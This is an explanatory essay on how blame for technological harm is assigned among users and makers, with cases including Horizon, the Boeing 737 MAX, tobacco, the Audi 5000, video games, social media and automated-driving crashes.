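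The law of evidence made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, which thought the requirement impractical. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. This is sensible for a speedometer or a till, since most machines work and proving it in every case would waste the court's time. Once a defendant produces evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to prove that the machine was reliable. But sub-postmasters could see only their own branch's screen and printouts, while Fujitsu held the error logs.

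Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, rang the Horizon helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He represented himself because he could not afford a lawyer, and the High Court found against him in 2007. He had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him. Many other sub-postmasters remember helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble.

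*No ordinary scandal* (2025), a news summary of the public inquiry's first findings, reports that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false gains and losses. Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors and could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who regularly gave evidence for the prosecution had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but it did not tell the people already convicted about the advice until 2020.

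In December 2019, after 555 sub-postmasters had sued as a group, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause, and had caused, apparent shortfalls. The judge compared the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs. The Court of Appeal began to quash convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

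The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025 by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, covers the human impact and compensation. Williams found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of their treatment, and at least 59 others told the inquiry that they had considered suicide. He also found that Post Office staff, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction" that its data was accurate. The later volumes will cover individual responsibility in detail. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest date for them, and the police were waiting to read them before recommending any charges.

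It took about 20 years to establish in court what some engineers had known in 1999. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, issued with its response to the first volume, reports that more than £1.2 billion in compensation has been paid to 9,100 people. In June 2026 members of Parliament were still pressing Fujitsu to contribute, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026).

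Many of the sub-postmasters had knowingly signed accounts that did not match the cash in the branch, because they could not open the next day without declaring a balance. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting on this basis. A few may have been thieves. The Court of Appeal decided 42 appeals in April 2021 and dismissed three, because the evidence in those cases did not depend on Horizon. Ministers accepted that the 2024 law would clear some guilty people, but thought this better than leaving hundreds of innocent people to appeal one at a time.

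### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, six minutes into its flight. The crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were new Boeing 737 MAXs, whose large engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

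Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. After Indonesian investigators published their preliminary report in November 2018, Boeing issued a statement that focused on Lion Air's maintenance and did not mention MCAS. Boeing also pointed out that a different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft a day earlier and landed safely by following an existing procedure. In April 2019, after the second crash, Boeing's chief executive told reporters that the pilots had not completely followed procedures. The next month Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, said at a hearing that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

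This account suited Boeing because it let the aircraft keep flying while the company revised the software. Boeing had also promised airlines that pilots who already flew the older 737 would need no simulator training for the MAX, which was a large part of its appeal. When Lion Air asked about simulator training in 2017, Boeing staff talked the airline out of it and mocked the request in private messages. Regulators also had interests to protect. A few weeks after the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but still let it fly.

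The fullest account of the design is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The engineers assumed, for example, that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS failure within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. According to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the findings, Boeing dismissed or inadequately addressed its own staff's safety concerns about MCAS. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report and had some interest in embarrassing a regulator run by a Republican administration, but the evidence came largely from Boeing's own documents.

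Indonesia's accident investigators identified a wider range of causes. Their final report, in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, and the lack of guidance in the manuals. But a repair shop in Florida had also miscalibrated the sensor, Lion Air's mechanics had failed to catch the error, and the previous crew had not properly reported what happened on their flight. The pilots of flight 610 also managed the emergency badly. The first officer struggled to find the right checklist, and the captain handed him the controls without making clear how hard it had been to hold the nose up.

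Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, blamed MCAS and said little about the crew. The American and French accident investigators agreed about MCAS but objected to the omission. The crew had left the engines at take-off power, and the resulting speed made it almost impossible to move the tail by hand after they had switched off its motor. The two sides also disagreed about the sensor. The Ethiopians thought it had an electrical fault, while the Americans thought a bird had hit it. Both sides had a national stake in the argument, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and Boeing is American.

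Boeing's first account lasted less than five months, until the second crash. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) puts the cost to Boeing in the billions of dollars. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But 157 of the 346 people killed in the two crashes died after the first had exposed the fault.

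### Control of the records

In the Horizon and Boeing cases, the organisation that held the technical records was among the first to accuse someone else. It was easy to accuse the person at the keyboard or the controls, who had visibly done something and would find it hard to answer without the records. Castleton, for example, could say that the computer was wrong but could not show where the error was.

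Boeing controlled less of the evidence than the Post Office did. It held the design documents, but every airliner carries a flight data recorder, which accident investigators take charge of by international agreement. Indonesian divers found the one from the Lion Air crash within days, and it showed the nose repeatedly going down as the pilots tried to raise it. Nobody outside Fujitsu and the Post Office had anything similar for Horizon. That probably explains much of the difference between five months and 20 years. A plane crash also kills many people at once, in public, while the sub-postmasters went to court one by one, often believing they were the only ones.

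The jaywalking campaign fits the pattern less well. The first accusations came from parents, newspapers and judges, who blamed drivers and had no special records. The car industry had none either, so it printed its own accident forms. Still, Graham and his colleagues evidently believed that whoever compiled the figures would have the advantage in deciding who was to blame.

Official findings against users are substantial for road deaths, secondary for the 737 MAX, and slight for Horizon. Drunk drivers kill thousands of people a year, and the crew of flight 302 left the engines at full power. In those two cases, most of what the makers said about users was true, but they left out what they knew, or could have found out, about the product. The Post Office went further and accused people of taking money that had never been missing.

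These cases are also famous because the first account turned out to be wrong. When a company is right to blame a user, as carmakers mostly were over complaints of sudden acceleration, there is no public inquiry and seldom a book. Three scandals therefore cannot show how often companies blame users wrongly. They do suggest asking early whether anyone outside the company has seen the logs. A company whose logs show it was not at fault has good reason to let an independent expert see them, so a refusal is evidence against it, but weak evidence, because lawyers also tell innocent clients to keep quiet.

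## How well have accusations against earlier technologies held up?

Users have faced false accusations, and critics, lawyers and reporters have also blamed products for harms the products did little or nothing to cause. Critics were right that cigarettes kill, but the claim that Audi 5000 cars accelerated by themselves was mostly wrong. The claim that violent video games turn teenagers into killers has little support, and scientists still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health.

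### Cigarettes

By the early 1950s, studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the American cigarette companies responded with an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, in which they said that nobody had proved the link. They continued to dispute it publicly for about 40 years. In 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, although the top lawyer at one of them, Brown & Williamson, had written in 1963 that it was. A federal judge found in 2006 that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

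In court the companies also argued that smokers knew the risks and chose to smoke. This was hard to reconcile with their claim that the danger was unproven, but juries still took it seriously. In 1988 a New Jersey jury considered the case of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer after smoking for some 40 years. It assigned 80% of the responsibility to her and 20% to the cigarette maker Liggett. Under the state's rules, her share was large enough to bar her estate's claim that the company had failed to warn her.

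The tobacco industry had a strong reason to dispute the dangers of passive smoking, because nobody could say that a waiter or a smoker's wife had chosen to breathe other people's smoke. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, describe how The Times of London covered one new study under a headline announcing "no significant danger" and put the number of people in the study at over 12,000. But the estimate for lung cancer rested on 47 married non-smokers who had the disease. It suggested that marrying a smoker multiplied the risk by about 1.1, but with so few patients the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.5 to 2.4, so the study could not show either a danger or its absence. The Tobacco Advisory Council, which the industry paid for, was using the article within three days.

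The best-known evidence on how such interests affect research comes from Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. They collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 and checked whether their authors had taken money from the tobacco industry or joined in activities it sponsored.

| Authors | Concluded "not harmful" | Concluded otherwise | Total |
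|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| No known ties | 10 | 65 | 75 |

The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were therefore 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94. After adjusting for the quality of the review, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero got an odds ratio of 88.4, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is so wide because only two of the reviews by authors with ties found harm. None of the other factors predicted the conclusion. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* misread the odds ratio when it reported that authors with ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. They were about seven times as likely, since 94% of their reviews reached that conclusion, compared with 13% of the others.

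A sevenfold difference is still very large, but it does not show that money changed any scientist's mind. The industry could have got the same result by paying scientists who already doubted the danger to write reviews. Either way, readers would be misled about the balance of expert opinion, especially as three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding. Researchers had to study smokers' families and colleagues to find out whether passive smoking was harmful, because nobody could tell from the authors' affiliations. *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2015) brought together 16 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) and found a raised risk for 11 conditions and no significant link for eight.

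Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, reviews a book by P.N. Lee, the statistician who had also led the study in The Times. Law objects that the book does not mention Lee's consulting for the tobacco industry, and separately disputes its argument on the evidence. He concedes that the risk to any one person is small. For lung cancer, he puts it at about the same as the risk from smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day.

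### Sudden acceleration in the Audi 5000

Multinational Monitor (1987), a magazine critical of large companies, reports that 107 customers had complained to Audi by early 1982 of accidents in which an Audi 5000 suddenly accelerated. Audi suggested that floor mats were trapping the accelerator pedal, and began the first of five recalls. In November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* interviewed drivers who insisted that they had been pressing the brake, and showed an Audi moving off on its own. It did not show viewers the canister of compressed air inside the car, which was connected by a hose to a hole that an expert had drilled in the transmission. The Truth About Cars' *In Defense of: The Audi 5000* (2007) calls the film deceptive, and also irrelevant because the complaints were about cars with drivers.

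Sales fell from about 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991. Time's *Autos Too Fast for Comfort* put the alleged toll at more than 1,300 accidents, five deaths and 441 injuries, and noted that the government was looking into similar complaints about other makes.

NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, asked another research centre in the Department of Transportation to study ten car models with a panel of outside experts. The resulting report, Pollard and Sussman (1989), *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, begins with the drivers' accounts of full engine power from a standstill and brakes that did not work. For the cause to be mechanical, the engine and brakes must have failed at the same time, and the brakes must then have started working again before anyone examined the car. Only a handful of the thousands of reported incidents left physical evidence of brake failure. Pollard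 and Sussman concluded that in the vast majority of incidents with no evident fault, the driver had most probably pressed the accelerator by mistake.

Two patterns in the complaints support the view that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal. Complaints fell steeply as a car's mileage rose, which would make sense if drivers were getting used to the pedals, whereas worn parts should have caused more trouble with age. Complaints were also about 60% lower for Audis fitted with a shift-lock, which keeps the car in "Park" until the driver presses the brake. This second pattern is not decisive, because a shift-lock ensures that the driver's foot is already on the brake when the car starts to move, which would help with an engine surge as well as a misplaced foot.

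The design of the car contributed too. In the models with the most complaints, the pedals were usually close together and felt alike, so a driver could press both with one foot, feel what seemed to be the brake, and move off. Many Audi buyers had previously driven large American cars with widely spaced pedals. Some Audi 5000s also had an electronic fault that raised the idling speed and pushed the car forward for up to two seconds. This push was much too weak to cause the accidents directly, but it could startle a driver. In three experiments with a total of 331 drivers, researchers triggered an unexpected surge of power, and on four occasions the driver hit the accelerator instead of the brake.

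A driver pressing the wrong pedal and a pedal layout that made the mistake more likely can both be but-for causes of the same crash. The Truth About Cars therefore goes too far in writing that the findings "fully exonerated" Audi. The accusation that the car accelerated by itself failed, but an accusation that its pedals were easy to confuse would have been largely correct and would also have pointed to the remedy that worked.

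Nearly everyone in the dispute had something at stake. *Manufacturing the Audi Scare* (1989), an opinion article in the Wall Street Journal, attacked the Center for Auto Safety, which had campaigned against Audi, for selling its research to plaintiffs' lawyers. The same month, Hely's *Audi Runaway Problem* (1989), published in Trial, a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers, called Audi's advertisements about driver error a public relations scheme. The advertisements served Audi's interest, but they cited NHTSA's research, and the evidence supported them on driver error.

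Television also affected the evidence. Complaints about the Audi 5000 peaked when network programmes discussed the problem. Pollard and Sussman suggest that some drivers blamed the car when they would otherwise have recognised their own mistake. Other drivers may have learned where to report a real incident, so the peak is consistent with both driver error and a fault in the car.

A few critics have never accepted the result, including Belt (2025), who argues in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* that the report is wrong. The question matters in practice because NHTSA, according to the National Academies, was using criteria from the 1989 study to sort new complaints long after electronics had replaced the throttle cable. Sorting complaints this way may make a regulator slow to notice a new fault.

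### Violent video games

After two students murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, reporters learned that both had played the shooting game *Doom*, and some of the victims' families sued game companies. Politicians and campaigners blamed games again after later shootings. Some had an interest in doing so. A week after the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, for example, the head of the National Rifle Association, which opposes gun control, attacked the makers of violent games.

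Nearly all boys play video games, so the fact that a young killer played violent ones is weak evidence that they made him violent. The better evidence concerns much milder aggression. In laboratory experiments, people who have just played a violent game may give a stranger a slightly longer blast of noise. In 2018, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull pooled 24 studies that had followed about 17,000 young people over time. Those who played violent games more later reported somewhat more physical aggression, such as fighting. The standardised effect was about 0.08 after the researchers allowed for earlier aggression and other differences. If one treats that figure as a correlation, squaring it shows that games account for about 0.6% of the variation in aggression.

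Other researchers doubt even this. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) published their analysis plan before examining data on about 1,000 British teenagers, so that they could not choose a method for its striking result. They used official age ratings to judge the violence in games, asked carers about the teenagers' behaviour, and found no link between the two. The American Psychological Association does accept a small link with aggressive acts such as yelling and pushing, but stated in 2020 that the evidence did not support blaming games for violence.

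School shootings are far too rare for any of these studies to measure directly. Arrests of American teenagers for violent crime fell by more than half in the two decades after 1994, while video games became more realistic and much more popular. Other changes could have hidden a small harmful effect, but a large effect is hard to reconcile with that decline.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, by seven votes to two. The majority found that the state's studies showed correlation at best, and effects no larger than those of other media, including cartoons. But California had to meet a very demanding standard of proof because games are protected speech. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, thought the same research was good enough for lawmakers to act on. Two of the justices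 who voted against the law objected that its wording was too vague, and warned against assuming that games were no different from books.

People do not blame games equally for all shootings. Patrick Markey and colleagues (2020) examined more than 200,000 news articles about 204 mass shootings. When the shooting took place at a school, articles were about eight times as likely to mention video games if the killer was white as if he was Black. In an accompanying experiment, students who read an invented report of a mass shooting were also more likely to blame games if the killer was white. Markey and colleagues think that people look for an outside explanation when a crime does not fit their racial stereotypes. The news figures alone cannot rule out other differences between the shootings, but the experiment changed only the killer's race. (Markey had already co-written a book defending games,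 so he had a professional stake in the subject too.)

### Social media and teenagers

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal research from Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who struggled with them more often said Instagram made them better than made them worse. The documents are good evidence that managers knew of a possible harm, but much weaker evidence that Instagram caused it, because the research relied on what girls believed about their own feelings and had no comparison group.

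Outside researchers disagree mainly about the size of the link between digital technology and teenagers' well-being. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt object that this figure mixes boys with girls and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, Haidt puts the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.20, or 2% to 4% of the variation. Even this higher correlation does not establish that social media makes girls unhappy, since unhappy girls may spend more time online.

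Experiments avoid this problem, but most of them study adults. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. An average of that size could mean that everybody benefits slightly, or that one person in ten makes a large gain of 0.9 standard deviations and the rest gain nothing. A company will naturally quote the average, while a plaintiff's lawyer will represent somebody from the one in ten. Haidt adds that such experiments miss any harm that comes from a whole school being online, since one teenager who quits loses touch with friends who have not. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026) also mentions evidence that moderate users are better off than non-users.

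Company money is common in social media research, as it was in research on passive smoking. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in leading journals and found that 49% had authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, although only 20% gave any sign of these ties. Among the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered.

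Industry ties were more common than expected in research on why users share false news, and less common in research on how platforms behave. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer studies of users to studies of products, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that companies may simply support people who already work on subjects the companies favor. In mental health research, the proportion of articles with ties was about what one would expect. Unlike Barnes and Bero, Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether researchers with ties reached conclusions more favorable to industry. Their findings therefore do not justify dismissing the small effects in the mental health studies as the product of company money, though fuller disclosure would make those effects easier to trust.

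Courts have reached conclusions about social media's harms sooner than researchers have. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and some of the law firms behind them are now also suing AI companies.

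Meta settled a larger case with 48 states on August 26, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company will pay up to $18 billion over ten years. About $5.3 billion of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and together paying the same amount. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. Meta denied wrongdoing. Florida's attorney general refused to join because he thought the terms were too lenient, and New Mexico had already won its own case.

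### Why verdicts and settlements do not settle the science

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies had been careless and whether, more probably than not, their carelessness had contributed substantially to one woman's harm. Her claim could be right even if social media does little to the average teenager, or wrong even if it harms millions. Another jury might judge the same evidence differently.

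The outcomes of lawsuits have not reliably shown whether a product caused the harm alleged. In four decades of lawsuits up to the mid-1990s, cigarette companies paid no damages to any smoker, even though scientists had long since established that smoking causes cancer. In the 1990s, makers of silicone breast implants agreed to pay billions of dollars to women who blamed the implants for diseases of the immune system. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found no convincing evidence that implants caused those diseases, although they did rupture and cause other local injuries.

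A settlement tells outsiders even less about causes, because a company can have good reason to pay for a claim it expects to defeat. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, cites an estimate that the four states in the Oakland trial wanted about $200 billion in penalties. The part of the settlement that Meta must pay whatever its rivals do is about $12.7 billion. Suppose that the only alternatives were losing the full $200 billion or paying nothing. Settling would then save money on average if Meta put its chance of losing at more than

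12.7 / 200 = 6.35%

or about one in 16. The true threshold depends on many other things, such as the cost of the new time limits and the chance of a smaller penalty. Still, Meta could have settled while believing that it would probably win.

The states also made claims that did not require proof of harm to mental health. Calvert lists three: that Meta deceived the public about risks, that it used unfair features to induce compulsive use, and that it collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Before the trial, the judge found that the first two claims raised factual disputes that had to be tried, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The settlement left those disputes undecided.

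The head of Instagram had begun testifying only the evening before Meta settled, and Meta's chief executive had not yet taken the stand. Interested parties announced a result anyway. The Open Markets Institute's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026), from a group that campaigns against corporate power, said the trial had made clear that Meta "knew and concealed the harms". Meta described the settlement as building on its "longstanding efforts" to support teenagers.

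Lawsuits can still help researchers, mainly by forcing companies to hand over documents, as the tobacco cases did. The Meta settlement provides for an independent auditor and a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. A time limit for millions of teenagers, starting on a known date, would give researchers a much better test than another survey, if Meta shares the data with people it does not pay.

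## Who is blamed when a car with automated driving crashes?

Modern cars record their speed, steering and braking, so there is usually better evidence about a crash than about a teenager's unhappiness. People still disagree over who is to blame when software was doing some of the driving. Much of the disagreement is about the person in the driver's seat, who may have had nothing to do but watch for half an hour.

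### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers sort driving systems into six levels, from 0 to 5. At levels 0 to 2, the system only assists a human driver. Tesla's Autopilot, at level 2, can steer and keep its distance from the car ahead, but the person at the wheel must watch the road throughout and is still legally the driver. At levels 3 to 5, the system does all the driving, at least in certain places or conditions, though at level 3 a person must be ready to take over when prompted. Waymo's robotaxis are at level 4 and carry no driver. Companies often test such systems with an employee behind the wheel, who has much the same job as a Tesla owner using Autopilot.

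Decades of research show that people are very poor at noticing when an automated system fails, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, summarises this research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe quotes a Toyota engineer who thought the worst case might be a car that needed its driver once every 200,000 miles. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year, roughly the American average, would have to step in about once every 15 years, perhaps with two seconds to do it.

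### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named the "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator, who often takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology.

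Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into shutting off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

The other case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. At very steep angles the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so it came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused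 on the pilots.

The operators made serious mistakes in both accidents, which Elish does not deny, but she objects that the coverage gave little attention to the people who had designed the controls and put off the maintenance. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She suggests that the manufacturer took the blame because the facts came out slowly and the technicians' screens had indicated that no dose had been delivered. Operators may be more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and famous and they could see that something was wrong, but three hand-picked cases cannot establish that as a rule.

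### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was alone in the car as its backup driver. Within days, the local police chief, Sylvia Moir, told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that she might seek charges against Vasquez.

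The NTSB took 20 months to report and had access to the car's data and cameras. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never determined where she was heading. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had set it to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. The Volvo's own emergency braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Uber had switched it off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other.

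Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down. One of her phones was streaming a television show. She looked away from the road about six seconds before the impact and looked back one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking. Her lawyers, however, said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday (2023).

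| Party | What the NTSB found | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Failed to watch the road because of her phone | Charged with negligent homicide; pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023; three years' probation |
| Uber | Assessed risks poorly, rarely checked its video of drivers, and had stopped putting a second employee in each car | No criminal charge; settled with the family; Arizona suspended its tests |
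| Herzberg | Crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly impaired by drugs | – |
| Arizona | Had no safety review for companies testing on its roads | None; it had not changed its rules when the NTSB reported |

The local prosecutor had once run a road safety campaign with Uber, so a neighbouring county reviewed the case against the company. Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that the county found "no basis for criminal liability". According to Fortune (2019), the county also advised the police, in the letter giving this finding, to investigate Vasquez further.

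Vasquez fits Elish's concept only partly. She had more control than the pilots of flight 447, since she only had to look up, and she was breaking a rule she knew. But Uber had her drive the same loop 73 times, alone by the end. It had also caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule in less than a year, even though it seldom checked. Her lawyer told the court that such a crash was bound to happen eventually, and the NTSB's vice chairman also called it predictable. If blame was misattributed, the mistake was to prosecute only her. That need not have been due to anyone's interests, since criminal law deals more easily with one person's careless act than with months of bad management.

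Under its regulations, the NTSB does not assign blame. Yet it named Vasquez's inattention as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's failings as "contributing" factors, although its findings suggest that working emergency brakes could also have saved Herzberg. Newsday then reported that the board had found Vasquez's failure to be the main cause. Even a neutral investigator selects among but-for causes, and the selection comes to seem more definite as other people repeat it.

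### How Tesla explains crashes

In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, on Autopilot, drove under a truck crossing the highway. Stilgoe, who studies how societies govern new technology, compared the public explanations. Florida police blamed the truck driver for failing to give way. Tesla called the circumstances exceptional and said that responsibility for safe driving remained with the driver. Mobileye, which had supplied part of the system, said emergency braking systems at the time were not designed for vehicles crossing from the side. The road safety agency NHTSA ordered no recall and advised drivers to read their manuals.

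The NTSB's later report, in September 2017, also faulted Autopilot's design. The system had allowed Brown to keep his hands off the wheel for 37 of his 37.5 minutes on Autopilot, and to use it on a type of road for which Tesla had not designed it. Brown's family did not blame Tesla.

These explanations are compatible, and most of them are probably true. Stilgoe complains that Tesla kept the lessons to itself. Tesla never publicly linked the crash to a flaw, but within months it changed the software to rely more on radar and to lock out drivers who ignored warnings. These changes do not prove that Tesla privately blamed its product. American courts generally refuse to treat repairs after an accident as proof of fault, because doing so would discourage companies from making them.

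Tesla also controls most of the evidence. The NTSB learned from the company's data that Brown's car had not detected the truck, but could not find out why. In a lawsuit over a later crash in Key Largo, Florida, Tesla said for years that it could not find the car's recording of the collision. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that an expert working for the victims had recovered the recording from the car's computer, and that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes. Tesla's lawyers said the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything.

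NHTSA later moved closer to the NTSB's view. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. In April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes, NHTSA reported that "foreseeable driver misuse" had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal ones. The phrase implies that both the driver and the company are at fault, because a company that can foresee misuse can usually discourage it.

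### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The April 2019 crash in Key Largo was the first in which a jury held Tesla liable for a death involving Autopilot. The driver, George McGee, dropped his phone, reached down for it and ran a stop sign at about 65 miles an hour. His car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car. Tesla argued that McGee was solely at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system.

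In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed only its own share:

0.33 × $129 million = about $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The jurors assigned two thirds of the fault to the driver, although Marquette's article suggests that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver "may not hold water with juries". But the division of fault affected less than a fifth of what Tesla had to pay, because the rest was punitive damages.

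The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Fintool's *Tesla Loses $243 Million Autopilot Verdict Appeal* (2026), and Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court. Tesla's supporters filed their arguments on July 9. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) correctly stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a party with a third of the fault may still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, so the foundation has to argue separately that Tesla did not. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three states want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million on Tesla's share. Business and insurance groups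 also back Tesla, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending.

### When nobody is driving

A robotaxi company cannot blame its driver, but it can blame other people on the road. Google published the crash record of its test cars between 2015 and 2017 and attributed all but one of the crashes to human drivers. Elish noticed that many were rear-end collisions and wondered whether the cars braked in ways that the drivers behind them did not expect. If so, the drivers and the software shared the blame. This was only a conjecture, however, and drivers who hit the car in front have usually been following too closely.

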